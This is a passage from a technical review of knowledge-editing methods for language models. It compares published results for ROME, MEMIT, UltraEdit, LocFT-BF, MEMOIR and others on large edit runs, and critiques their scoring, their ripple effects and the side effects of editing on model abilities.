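The last row may be too strict. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, marked the answers and had instructions to count a repeated answer as incorrect. A person who read "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" several times would still learn who won the prize. The last row therefore counts two kinds of edit as failures, those that did not put the fact into the model and those that did but left the model unable to stop properly. The row above it, where ROME, MEMIT and FT-M score between 70% and 78%, is probably a better estimate of how often the edit put the fact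 into the model. Editors might fix some failures of the second kind by training the model to stop after the answer.

### A thousand edits in a row

Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 QAEdit edits one after another and tested the model at the end. These are the results for Llama 3, again as percentages.

| Method | Efficacy, usual test | Efficacy, realistic test | Specificity, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
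| FT-M | 92.5 | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| ROME | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| MEMIT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GRACE | 36.8 | 2.2 | 100 |
| WISE | 52.6 | 7.2 | 10.4 |

ROME and MEMIT failed even on the lenient test, so the stricter scoring doesn't explain their collapse. FT-M kept the most edits but ruined almost all the unrelated answers. GRACE protected those answers but almost never gave the new ones. The paper reports an average efficacy of 9.3% for all methods other than FT-M, but that figure includes FT-M. Without it, the average across the three models is about 3%.

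The model began to lose edits well before the thousandth. In a smaller test, the researchers used MEMIT to make 100 edits to Llama 3 in five batches of 20. The first batch worked well at first, but its success rate dropped sharply as more batches were added. The later batches worked less well than the first even when they were new.

Larger batches helped MEMIT, which did best when it made all 1,000 edits at once. Even then, it got less than 30% of them right on the realistic test. FT-M got worse with larger batches and did best with one edit at a time.

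### Why these failures do not settle the question

The studies' results conflict for some methods. Li and colleagues found that GRACE reduced Llama 2's exam scores to zero within 100 edits, but Yang and colleagues found that 1,000 GRACE edits to the chat version left all unrelated answers intact. GRACE doesn't change the original weights, so the zero probably came from a problem with the setup. MEND left exam scores almost unchanged after 1,000 edits in Li and colleagues' study, but in Yang and colleagues' tests the edited models got every question wrong, whether or not it concerned an edited fact.

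The results for repaired ROME are equally confusing. Its efficacy was 97.9% after 5,000 edits to GPT-J in *Rebuilding ROME*, but almost zero after 1,000 edits in Yang and colleagues' study. Part of the difference comes from scoring, because *Rebuilding ROME* uses CounterFact's more lenient rule, and the models also differ. A failure in one of these experiments may therefore be due to the method, its settings, the model or an error in the code.

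These experiments show that the tested versions of these methods could not sustain long runs of edits on the models used. They cannot show that every method must fail, because another way of combining edits might avoid the damage. Yang and colleagues call their work an "existence proof" of problems with evaluation, not a survey of every method. No model in these studies had more than 12 billion weights, and most runs made one edit at a time, which is the hardest way to use MEMIT.

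The criticism of scoring has held up better than the edit counts. In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, Jung, Son and Lim (2026) made 743 ZsRE edits, one at a time, to an eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model. AlphaEdit's efficacy was 88.2% with teacher forcing but 53.8% without it. Their own method, GLIME, fell from 91.5% to 67.0%. AlphaEdit clearly improves on MEMIT, which scored zero either way, but its higher figure alone would lead readers to expect far too much of it.

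Some recent papers have fixed only part of the problem. *HoReN* (2026) reports tests without teacher forcing, in which the model has to continue from its own text. But the tests still cut off the model's answer at the length of the correct one and count the share of matching tokens, so a model that correctly answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then repeated the name endlessly would score 100%.

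## Experiments with a hundred thousand to two million edits

The strongest experimental answer to Pinter and Elhadad is UltraEdit, an editing method whose developers made up to two million edits to a single model. Other groups have reported runs of 100,000 and 500,000 edits. On the usual tests, these models still gave most of the new answers, whereas MEMIT, applied one edit at a time, had ruined models within a few thousand edits. But UltraEdit's scores drop sharply under stricter tests, and its developers checked general abilities after only 20,000 edits.

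### How UltraEdit makes an edit

UltraEdit usually takes 100 edits at a time and changes several of the model's feed-forward matrices, such as 12 in Llama 3 or two in Mistral. The procedure in *UltraEdit* has five steps for each matrix:

1. The editor runs the model on a question followed by the wanted answer, and records the vector h that enters the matrix at the answer's position.
2. It computes the gradient g at the matrix's output, which shows how changes in that output would affect the probability of the answer.
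3. It updates the running average and spread of h and g over all edits so far, and uses them to normalize both vectors.
4. It sets the wanted change in the output to v = −η‖h̃‖²g̃, where h̃ and g̃ are the normalized vectors and η is one millionth.
5. After doing this for all 100 edits, it solves for a single change to the matrix, Δ = (HᵀH + I)⁻¹HᵀV, and adds it to the weights.

The rows of H are the vectors h, the rows of V are the wanted changes v, and I is the identity matrix. This Δ is a compromise between producing the wanted changes and keeping Δ small. If a group contains only one edit, with h = (3, 0) and v = (1, 2), then Δ has the rows (0.3, 0.6) and (0, 0), and the output for h moves by (0.9, 1.8), which is 90% of the wanted change. The output for (0, 3), an input at right angles to h, does not change.

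UltraEdit skips MEMIT's slow search for each new value and needs only one forward and one backward pass through the model per fact. It does not require identifying which words name the subject, and it keeps running averages instead of a list of past edits. But its formula has no term for the model's original knowledge or for earlier edits, so it restrains changes equally in all directions. It therefore relies on normalization to keep its updates small and nearly at right angles to each other.

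The developers tested this by removing the normalization. Over 20,000 ZsRE edits, average efficacy on three models fell from 84.5% to 36.2%. As in the similar test of StableEdit, this was the models' score before any editing, so the edits without normalization had no effect. When they kept the normalization but stopped updating the averages, efficacy collapsed to 1.1%, far below the score before editing.

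### Scores after two million edits

No existing test set was large enough for a run of this length, so the team built UltraEditBench from Wikidata. It has 2,008,326 records, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the questions. Each record contains a question to edit, a reworded version of that question and an unrelated question. The table gives efficacy, generalization and specificity as percentages, all measured after the last edit. The four models have six to eight billion weights.

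| Model | Unedited | After 20,000 edits | After 2 million edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 22.0 / 21.5 / 22.2 | 84.0 / 76.6 / 64.0 | 81.7 / 76.8 / 76.4 |
| Mistral | 30.8 / 29.9 / 31.1 | 83.7 / 77.3 / 67.3 | 81.7 / 77.3 / 77.1 |
| Llama 3 | 27.3 / 26.4 / 27.2 | 85.7 / 81.3 / 68.7 | 83.5 / 79.1 / 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 26.0 / 25.2 / 26.4 | 79.0 / 71.5 / 64.1 | 80.7 / 75.8 / 76.0 |

When the number of edits increased a hundredfold, efficacy fell by at most 2.4 points, and for Qwen2.5 it rose slightly. Efficacy and generalization scores after one million edits were within half a point of those after two million. If these scores measure what they seem to measure, forgetting is no longer much of an obstacle.

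The specificity scores are a reason for doubt. If the edits had left unrelated answers alone, specificity would have stayed at the unedited level of 22 to 31%, but it rose to 76 to 78%. After two million edits, Qwen2.5 did slightly better on the unrelated questions than on reworded questions about the edited facts. Some of the "unrelated" questions may overlap with facts elsewhere in the set. The edits may also have taught the models something general, such as what kind of answer the benchmark requires.

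Results on FEVER, a set of claims that a model has to label as supported, refuted or undecidable, point to the second explanation, that editing teaches a model the form of the answers. Unedited Llama 3 scored 0.02% on the claims to be edited and 0.3% on unrelated ones. Random guessing among the three labels would score far higher, so the model presumably wasn't answering in the expected form. After 20,000 edits, it scored 95.4% on the edited claims and 67.1% on the unrelated ones. Some of the rise in efficacy on UltraEditBench may have the same cause, in which case the models stored fewer new facts than their scores suggest.

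The models did forget on WikiBigEdit, the set of real changes to Wikidata. Ma and colleagues ran the same test with StableEdit, their refinement of UltraEdit. The table shows efficacy as a percentage.

| Model | Unedited | UltraEdit, 17,000 edits | UltraEdit, 500,000 edits | StableEdit, 17,000 edits | StableEdit, 500,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 30.0 | 73.8 | 66.5 | 75.1 | 71.5 |
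| Mistral | 39.1 | 76.0 | 71.8 | 78.9 | 74.5 |
| Llama 3 | 24.9 | 79.6 | 69.0 | 81.2 | 72.4 |

Half a million edits is almost exactly the number a developer would have to make in the five months between two releases. After that many edits with UltraEdit, Llama 3 would get about 31% of the answers wrong, even on this lenient test. With StableEdit, it would get about 28% wrong. It's unclear why models edited with UltraEdit forget here but hardly at all on UltraEditBench. Perhaps UltraEditBench's answers are easier to guess, since 45% of its records are about people and many of the questions ask for a profession or a nationality.

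Edits with long answers seem harder. In a test where each edit was a passage of text, UltraEdit's efficacy on Mistral fell from 92.9% after 500 edits to 62.8% after 1,000, although it held steady or improved on the other three models.

### What counts as a correct answer

*UltraEdit* defines efficacy as the share of edited questions for which the model's top prediction matches the target. The definition doesn't specify how the test handles answers of several tokens, although it seems to require an exact match between whole answers.

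The paper's examples suggest that it uses teacher forcing. Asked for the profession of a man named Shamsulanuar Nasarah, unedited Llama 3 supposedly answered "Shician". The right answer was "Politician". No model would normally write "Shician", but joining two separate predictions would produce it. The model first predicts "Sh", the start of the man's name. The test then shows it "Polit", the start of the right answer, and it predicts "ician". A failed edit in the same list has "Saintouguin" where the right answer is "plouguin".

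If the test also gives credit for each matching token, "Shician" gets half marks. That would explain how unedited models could score 22 to 31% on obscure Wikidata facts.

The team also tried a stricter test on ZsRE, where its standard run has 20,000 edits. The model answered freely, and another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, judged the whole answer using instructions from *The Mirage of Model Editing*. The table shows efficacy on the usual test, followed by efficacy according to the judge.

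| Method | Mistral | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraEdit | 85.3 → 24.5 | 90.1 → 52.9 | 82.0 → 32.7 |
| RLEdit | 72.6 → 7.8 | 91.3 → 47.1 | 84.7 → 17.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 0 → 0 | 74.3 → 58.5 | 16.3 → 0.1 |

UltraEdit's ZsRE scores fell by 37 to 61 points, and on Llama 3 it fell behind AlphaEdit. The team used the judge only for ZsRE, so the share of the two million facts that the edited models would give correctly to a user is unknown. If UltraEditBench scores fell as much as the ZsRE scores did, that share would be well under two-thirds on every model.

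The judge's instructions count a repeated answer as wrong, so in some of the failures the model may have answered correctly but not stopped. A test by another group, which includes some of the researchers behind *The Mirage of Model Editing*, makes this seem a minor factor. *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) added a marker to every target answer to tell the model where to stop. Even so, after only 3,000 ZsRE edits with UltraEdit, efficacy was 34.9% on Llama 3, 40.4% on Mistral and 40.1% on Qwen2.5. On WikiBigEdit, UltraEdit reached 72.7% on Llama 3 and 74.2% on Qwen2.5 with the same strict scoring, so it does put many real facts into some models.

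Yang and colleagues were promoting their own method, but their ZsRE results are in the same low range as those the UltraEdit team got from its judge. The comparison in Ma and colleagues' paper is less useful as a check because its UltraEdit scores match the original ones to two decimal places, which suggests that the researchers copied them.

### Damage to the rest of the model

The UltraEdit team tested Llama 3's general abilities after up to 20,000 edits, using MMLU and tasks on sentiment, paraphrase and logical inference. The scores hardly differed from those of the unedited model. Ma and colleagues tested up to 30,000 edits on five language-understanding tasks and found that models edited with StableEdit, UltraEdit and RLEdit largely kept their performance.

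Yang and colleagues made up to 100,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The general abilities of the models edited with UltraEdit and RLEdit declined sharply beyond 20,000 edits. This is consistent with the UltraEdit team's results, because that team stopped testing just where the decline began. It is harder to reconcile with the results at 30,000 edits, but those tests only required the model to classify sentences, while Yang and colleagues also tested arithmetic and translation. Earlier experiments with MEMIT had shown that arithmetic can suffer well before multiple-choice scores do.

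A model with two million edits could therefore score above 80% on UltraEditBench and still be unable to do much else. Researchers would have to run the same general tests on such a model to rule this out. Until then, the two-million-edit result shows only that the model still produces the benchmark's answers.

### Speed and memory

Speed is the part of the objection that UltraEdit answers best. Ma and colleagues list the seconds each method takes per edit on Llama 3. The last column shows these times multiplied by two million.

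| Method | Seconds per edit | Time for two million edits |
|---|---|---|
| UltraEdit | 0.07 | 39 hours |
| StableEdit | 0.10 | 56 hours |
| RLEdit | 0.22 | 5 days |
| MEND | 1.12 | 26 days |
| MALMEN | 1.44 | 33 days |
| AlphaEdit | 6.02 | 139 days |

Yang and colleagues measured about 0.2 seconds per edit for UltraEdit on the same model. At that rate, the edits would take five days instead of 39 hours. UltraEdit could process one day's 3,350 new and changed facts from WikiBigEdit in four to twelve minutes, depending on which rate is used. Pinter and Elhadad's 100 million facts would take only 81 days at the faster rate, if the rate held and the model still worked after that many edits.

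UltraEdit also uses less than a third as much graphics memory as earlier leading methods. According to its developers, it was the only method at the time that could edit a seven-billion-parameter model on a 24-gigabyte consumer graphics card. RLEdit also needs practice edits for training, and the UltraEdit team gave it as many of these as real edits in their tests.

### Fine-tuning on the whole list

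Fine-tuning did badly in most earlier studies of model editing. Yang and colleagues blame the order in which those studies presented the facts. The studies usually trained the model on one fact until it had learned it, then moved on to the next and never returned. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole list several times.

To compare the two, they divided 1,000 ZsRE facts into five groups of 200 and fine-tuned Llama 3. When they trained it on one fact at a time, the final model got 51% of the first group right, 71% of the second, 76% of the third, 86% of the fourth and 96% of the last. After five passes through the whole list, it got between 97% and 99% of every group right.

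With this procedure, updating the weights after every fact still harmed the model's general abilities, but averaging the updates over small batches reduced the harm. The researchers then tried fine-tuning different parts of the model, with 160 options in Llama 3 alone. Tuning almost any part could teach the model the new facts, but tuning only the second feed-forward matrix of a late layer usually did little damage. They call the resulting method LocFT-BF.

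The table shows their results on Llama 3 after 3,000 edits, with the model generating its answers freely instead of under teacher forcing. The first two columns of scores give efficacy and generalization. The last gives the model's average score on five general tests after the ZsRE edits. Its average before editing was 57.3%.

| Method | ZsRE | WikiBigEdit | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LocFT-BF | 99.0 / 75.8 | 98.9 / 73.8 | 57.0 |
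| RLEdit | 66.7 / 59.4 | 71.1 / 63.3 | 57.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 / 40.6 | 64.7 / 51.2 | 54.7 |
| UltraEdit | 34.9 / 22.7 | 72.7 / 65.4 | 55.9 |
| MEMIT | 26.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 10.8 | 25.7 |

With 100,000 ZsRE edits, LocFT-BF had near-perfect efficacy on Llama 3 and the seven-billion-weight Qwen2.5, and it preserved their general abilities. With 100,000 edits to the 72-billion-weight Qwen2.5, efficacy was 99.8% and generalization 57.6%, while the average score on the general tests fell from 64.8% to 62.5%. This is better evidence than the two-million-edit run, despite using a twentieth as many edits, because the scoring is strict and the researchers also tested the model's general abilities.

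The weak point is generalization. More than 40% of reworded questions got a wrong answer. Training on several versions of each fact may help. On CounterFact, adding five versions of each prompt with random text in front raised generalization on Llama 3 from 33.2% to 50.9%. But CounterFact's generalization questions also consist of the original prompt with irrelevant text in front, so this result doesn't show that the model would handle real rewordings.

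Yang and colleagues describe the 100,000 edits as sequential, but their method trains the model on the whole list many times, which is closer to what this report calls batch editing. To add new facts later, the developer has to keep the old list and fine-tune on all of it again, either immediately or after collecting more edits. UltraEdit does a different task, because it processes each fact once and can then discard it.

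Whether this matters depends on how long the repeated training takes. For WikiBigEdit facts and Llama 3, LocFT-BF took 0.54 seconds per fact in the researchers' own code and 0.03 seconds in LlamaFactory, a widely used program for fine-tuning. If a developer added 3,350 facts a day for 150 days and retrained on the full list every day, the training would take about 237 days with the slower version, more than the 150 days available, or 13 days with the faster one. Weekly retraining would cut both figures to about a seventh. Repeated retraining is therefore practical if the times per fact hold for half a million facts and the method still works with that many.

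### Larger models

The UltraEdit team also edited Phi-4, with 14 billion weights, and Gemma 3, with 27 billion, and reports that accuracy held up. Yang and colleagues had less success with UltraEdit on a larger model. After 1,000 ZsRE edits, UltraEdit scored 44.1% on the seven-billion-weight Qwen2.5. On the 14-billion-weight version, it scored 12.5% when they edited the same layers and 34.2% when they edited layers at the same relative depth. RLEdit also did worse on the larger model. Other layers might have worked better, but searching for them takes a lot of computation in a large model. LocFT-BF was less sensitive to the choice of layers and scored at least 98% at every size from 7 to 72 billion weights.

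### A separate memory for edits

*MEMOIR* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025) leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the edits in an extra matrix that starts out empty. Each edit may change only some of the matrix's columns. The method chooses these columns by finding the 4,096 largest of the 14,336 numbers in the vector that enters the layer, then using a fixed shuffle to match their positions to columns. Similar questions produce similar vectors, so the method chooses mostly the same columns for them.

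MEMOIR records the columns used for each edit. When a user asks a question, it finds the past edit whose columns overlap most with those the question would select. If the overlap is large enough, the layer adds the output of that edit's columns to its own. Otherwise the model answers as if nobody had edited it.

The team made ZsRE edits to Llama 3 one at a time. These are efficacy, generalization and specificity as percentages:

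| Method | 7,000 edits | 15,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| MEMOIR | 92 / 85 / 99 | 87 / 78 / 98 |
| GRACE | 100 / 31 / 100 | 99 / 28 / 100 |
| WISE | 59 / 57 / 100 | 43 / 41 / 100 |
| AlphaEdit | 2 / 2 / 0 | 2 / 2 / 0 |

MEMOIR generalizes much better than GRACE and preserves unrelated answers almost as well. The specificity scores here are not comparable with UltraEdit's, because they measure whether answers stay the same, while UltraEdit's measure whether answers are correct.

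The UltraEdit paper objects that methods of this kind need more storage with every edit. For MEMOIR this is a small problem. Its record of each edit has 14,336 yes-or-no entries and takes about 1.8 kilobytes, so two million edits would need 3.6 gigabytes, though the program would have to search all the records for every question. Interference between edits is the more likely limit. Each edit uses 29% of the columns, so two edits with unrelated selections would share about 1,170 columns on average. Efficacy had already fallen from 94% after 1,000 edits to 87% after 15,000.

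### Why papers disagree about AlphaEdit

AlphaEdit scored 2% after 7,000 edits in the MEMOIR tests and 74% after 20,000 in the UltraEdit tests, with the same model and set of facts. The table shows these and some other results on ZsRE.

| Source | Model | Edits | Edits at a time | Efficacy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3 | 1,000 | 1 | 84 |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3 | 7,000 | 1 | 2 |
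| Wang and colleagues | Mistral | 1,000 | 1 | 85 |
| *UltraEdit* | Llama 3 | 20,000 | 100 | 74 |
| *UltraEdit* | Mistral | 20,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Ma and colleagues | Llama 3 | 20,000 | 100 | 86 |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 3 | 3,000 | chosen by trial | 65 |
| Yang and colleagues | Mistral | 3,000 | chosen by trial | 3 |

For Llama 3, batch size is a likely explanation for why one run worked and the other failed, since edits made in a batch interfere less with each other. The run that worked made 20,000 edits in groups of 100, so it changed the weights only 200 times, while the run that failed made 7,000 edits one at a time and so changed the weights 35 times as often.

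The results for Mistral don't fit this explanation. AlphaEdit reached 85% on Mistral after 1,000 separate changes to the weights but scored zero after 200 grouped ones. The teams used different versions of Mistral, and their settings may also have differed. Even when both used the same Llama 3 model, facts and group size, Ma and colleagues got 86% and the UltraEdit team got 74%.

AlphaEdit's results also depend on the kind of fact being edited. In the UltraEdit team's tests on Llama 3, it scored 63% on WikiBigEdit, 6% on FEVER and 5% on UltraEditBench. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it corrected 100 sentences in made-up biographies without much trouble, but after 600 corrections the model's perplexity on the corrected text had risen from about 6 to about 8,500.

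RLEdit's results are just as inconsistent. The UltraEdit paper reports 14.3% efficacy on FEVER with GPT-J, while Ma and colleagues report 97.3% for the same number of edits. In the UltraEdit paper's tests on Qwen2.5, RLEdit scored 84.7% on ZsRE, 2.8% on WikiBigEdit and zero on FEVER. A developer therefore can't choose an editing method from a published score alone, and would first have to test it on the model and the kind of facts in question.

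## Whether one edit is enough to change one fact

In the runs described so far, one edit counts as one changed fact, but many changes have ripple effects on other facts. When Johnny Depp has a new son, for example, Lily-Rose Depp has a new brother. If an editor has to add every such consequence separately, keeping a model current takes many more edits than there are changes in the world.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) use the Depp example in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* to introduce RippleEdits, a test set for the consequences of edits. They define an edit's severity as the number of facts it should affect. Moving Rome from Italy to France would be a severe edit because it would also change the country of the Colosseum and the language people speak in Rome. Giving the musician Prince another sibling would affect far fewer facts.

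### What RippleEdits tests

RippleEdits has six kinds of question. The examples in the table are for an edit that gives Prince a new sibling. Answers to the first four kinds should reflect the edit, and answers to the last two should not change.

| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Logical consequence | Who is the new person's sibling? |
| Fact about the new object | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? |
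| Subject described indirectly | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? |
| Another name for the subject | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? |
| Older answer that is still true | Who is Prince's sibling, apart from the new one? |
| Other fact about the subject | Who is Prince's mother? |

The paper's abstract lists 5,000 edits, but the breakdown in the paper adds up to 4,000. Half of those 4,000 are real facts that had recently entered or changed in Wikidata. The rest are invented changes, 1,000 to random subjects and 1,000 to popular ones. Each edit comes with an average of about 19 to 27 questions. Cohen and colleagues wrote the logical rules by hand for 54 relations and went no further than two steps from the edited fact.

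They scored only edits that had worked, and only questions for which the model could already produce the other facts needed. For example, asking about the siblings of a woman's newly added son is a fair test only if the model could already name her other children.

The researchers compared ROME, MEMIT and MEND with putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the seven-billion-weight LLaMA on two kinds of question.

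| Edits | Logical consequences: ROME | Logical consequences: fact in prompt | Other facts about the subject: ROME | Other facts about the subject: fact in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subjects | 54.3 | 71.1 | 38.9 | 69.6 |
| Popular subjects | 22.0 | 57.2 | 20.6 | 78.0 |

Averaged across all models and kinds of question, the editing methods scored between 38% and 66%. The low scores on other facts about the subject are at least as worrying as the failures to update the consequences of the edit, because the model had answered all the questions about those other facts correctly before the edit. After a ROME edit to a popular subject, LLaMA got about four-fifths of them wrong.

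Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 of the questions that LLaMA got wrong after ROME edits. The model kept its old answer in only 20.5% of them. In 45% it gave a non-answer such as "unknown", and in the rest it gave a wrong object or unrelated text. So the edits often changed the model's answers about linked facts without making them correct.

The prompt method had an advantage here, because the experimenters always supplied the one relevant fact. In actual use, a program would first have to find that fact among all the facts it stores.

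### Newer scores on the same test

Those results are dated, since the models are from 2023 or earlier and better editing methods have appeared. *SUIT* (2025) tested 100 single edits to popular subjects. Models edited with AlphaEdit answered 21.0% of the questions about logical consequences correctly, compared with 25.7% for SUIT's own method and 18.8% for MEMIT. AlphaEdit scored 59.7% on other facts about the subject and 100% on other names for it. All three methods scored zero on questions that describe the subject indirectly. In the original study, ROME and MEMIT scored nearly 40% on this type of question with GPT-2, so the zero may partly reflect which questions qualified for the test.

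That selection makes scores hard to compare in general. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that RippleEdits scores cover only edits that passed a first check. In its tests, between 18 and 99 of 100 edits passed, depending on the method and model, so the averages cover different sets of facts.

In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026), retrieval scored 43.8% on RippleEdits with the seven-billion-weight Qwen2.5, compared with 16.8% for AlphaEdit, 14.5% for ROME and 14.2% for WISE. The paper's own editing method, INLAY, scored 28.7%, which the paper acknowledges is worse than retrieval. Even retrieval failed more than half of the test.

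*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five editing methods on GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed with the edit did change, but the edits also spoiled 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. GLAME, which uses a graph of related facts, spoiled the fewest, at 54.5%. AlphaEdit spoiled the most, at 71.2%, although it is designed to protect existing knowledge.

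The damage was greater for facts whose keys were close to the edited fact's key. This fits the theory that an edit spills over to other facts in proportion to how much their keys overlap with the edited fact's key, although Huang and colleagues found only a correlation. The right consequences of an edit followed more often when the keys were moderately close, but could follow less often when they were very close, because linked facts often need different new answers.

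Huang and colleagues propose handling the whole group of facts at once. A program uses logical rules to list the consequences of an edit and collects nearby facts that should stay the same. It then chooses the new values together and makes no edit if these values seem unlikely to produce the right answers. Huang and colleagues report gains of at least 7% on the RippleEdits measures. *ChainEdit* (2025) also uses logical rules to spread an edit to linked facts. Both approaches still make several edits for one change in the world, but they automate the extra ones.

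### Comparison with an ideal reasoner

RippleEdits covers consequences that are certain, but many consequences are only probable. If someone turns out to have studied at a school of architecture, she is more likely to be an architect. There is no agreed answer to how much an edit should raise such a probability in a model trained on text from the internet, so Hase and colleagues made an artificial world in which they could calculate one.

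They took people, places and other subjects from Wikidata and made some properties depend on others. For example, a person's school affected the odds of each occupation, and a place of birth affected the odds of each citizenship. They then generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about 100,000 true facts, mixed in some false sentences, and trained a model with 83 million weights on this text. The model memorized more than 90% of the facts.

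Their ideal reasoner is a Bayesian model, which updates its probabilities as evidence arrives. To estimate the probability that a person went to a given school, it counts the sentences that name each school, adds one to each count, and divides the given school's count by the total. An edit counts as 1,000 more sentences stating the new fact, or as many as it takes to make that fact 95% certain.

Suppose there are only two schools, A and B. Nine sentences state that Arthur attended A and none state that he attended B, so the reasoner is 10/11, or 91%, certain of A. After an edit that counts as 1,000 sentences for B, it is 1,001/1,011, or 99%, certain of B. If 10% of A's former students are politicians and 80% of B's are, the probability that Arthur is a politician should rise from 16% to 79%.

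Hase and colleagues edited their language model by fine-tuning a small set of added weights, and compared it with the ideal reasoner on 5,000 test cases. The model always learned the edited fact, and what it had learned about other subjects hardly changed. But when an edit should have changed the most likely answer to a linked question, the model gave the new answer only 1% of the time. For example, one edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied. This should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make that change. It also completed the sentence about where she had studied correctly, but did not accept the same statement as true.

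The 1% score sounds worse than it is. The ideal reasoner works out a person's occupation from the school alone and ignores sentences that state the occupation directly. This is correct in the artificial world, where the school sets the odds for each of those sentences. In real life, someone who had often read that Coates was a producer would have good reason to keep believing it after learning that she went to a different university. The model is also tiny, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger one might do better. Still, the test shows that training a model on one new sentence does not automatically make it revise related beliefs.

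### Edits that work through shortcuts

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* suggests why the consequences don't follow. It compares editing to an adversarial attack, in which someone makes small, meaningless changes to an input to force a model to give a chosen output. An editing method also looks for a small change that produces a chosen output, so it may find a shortcut from a name to an answer that bypasses the meaning of the sentence.

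The researchers tested nine locate-then-edit methods on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, making 2,000 edits with each method, 100 at a time. One edit changed the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. They had the edited model complete the sentence "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". If the edit had changed the fact, the model would not continue with "English". They also reversed the test by editing with the negative sentence and asking the positive question.

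The table shows the percentage of the time that Llama 3 gave the target word, here "English", after MEMIT edits. MQuAKE is a test set built around multi-step questions, and WikiCounterfact is another set of false facts.

| Test set | Edit "is", question "is" | Edit "is", question "is not" | Edit "is not", question "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 81.5 |
| ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 83.5 |
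| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 79.0 |
| WikiCounterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 43.6 |

Only the first column should be high. The way these methods work helps explain the second column. They change what a layer returns at the last token of the subject's name, and in these models a token's vector depends only on the text up to that point. Since "is" and "is not" come after the name, the edit has the same effect at that token in both sentences. Only the later layers can take the "not" into account.

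The paper claims that all nine methods "collapse entirely" on all four test sets, but its WikiCounterfact results contradict this, since no method there made Llama 3 give the target word after "is not" more than 8.2% of the time. The main tables also have no scores for unedited models, so it is unclear how much of the failure comes from editing and how much from a general difficulty with negation. A model that still represented Darrieux as a French speaker could also complete the negative sentence with "English", which would be correct according to its old knowledge.

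In a second, more convincing test, the researchers showed Qwen2.5 a whole statement, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English", and asked whether it was true. After MEMIT edits, the model gave the new answer to 93.4% of direct CounterFact questions but classified only 37.3% of the matching statements as true. On ZsRE the figures were 96.5% and 48.8%, and on MQuAKE 69.9% and 14.9%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model rejected most of the new facts on CounterFact and MQuAKE.

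All nine methods are locate-then-edit methods, so the result doesn't prove that every kind of edit is a shortcut. But the model in the Bayesian test had the same problem with true-or-false statements after fine-tuning, so switching to another kind of editing may not solve it.

### A model that misjudges evidence

Edits can also affect how a model uses information about unedited subjects. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, studied what happens when a document contradicts what a model remembers. The model should believe the document if it reports a genuine update, but keep its own answer if the document is wrong or out of date.

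Anand made 1,000 CounterFact edits to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, using either MEMIT or gentle LoRA fine-tuning. The test covered 174 facts about other subjects that the model had reliably recalled before the edits. For each fact, Anand gave the model four passages. One matched the stored fact, one reported a genuine update, one made a false claim, and one made the same false claim with an unsupported appeal to authority.

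A decision's confidence is the size of the gap between the log probabilities of the passage's answer and the remembered answer, whichever is higher. Ideally, the errors would be among the decisions with small gaps, so that a system could act on the confident decisions and leave the others to a person. To test this, Anand ranked the decisions by gap size and computed the error rate for the most confident one, the most confident two, and so on. The final score is roughly the average of these rates.

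Unlike accuracy, the score depends on where the wrong decisions rank by confidence. Suppose one of four decisions is wrong, so accuracy is 75%. If the wrong decision is the least confident, the error rates for the one, two, three and four most confident decisions are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and the score is about 0.06. If it is the most confident, those error rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the score is about 0.52.

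Any change to the weights might harm a model, so Anand also added random changes of the same size to the same layers, and larger ones in further tests.

| Change to the model | MMLU score (%) | Perplexity | Rise in error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.75 | 9.8 | 0 |
| Random changes of equal size | 62.50 | 9.9 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 edits with gentle LoRA | 62.75 | 29.0 | 0.107 |
| 1,000 edits with MEMIT | 60.50 | 11.5 | 0.102 |
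| Severe random changes | 37.25 | 26.0 | 0.088 |

The LoRA edits left the exam score unchanged but raised the error score about twenty times as much as random changes of equal size did. Random changes that ruined the exam score harmed the model's judgement slightly less than either set of edits did. LoRA made the model less likely to accept what documents said and MEMIT made it more likely to, but both made it worse at telling which documents were reliable.

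Anand then tested question answering with retrieved documents. Every question came with one correct document, one outdated one and one deliberately misleading one, which made the test harsher than ordinary use. The unedited model got 59.2% of the questions right. After 1,000 edits, this fell to 47.1% with LoRA and 45.4% with MEMIT.

The unchanged MMLU score is weaker evidence than it looks. All the MMLU scores in the study are multiples of 0.25 percentage points, which suggests a sample of 400 questions and a margin of error of almost five points for each score. Perplexity also tripled with LoRA, so that model was damaged. With Mistral, the error score rose by between 0.047 and 0.149, depending only on the order of the same 1,000 edits. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, though its direction was consistent.

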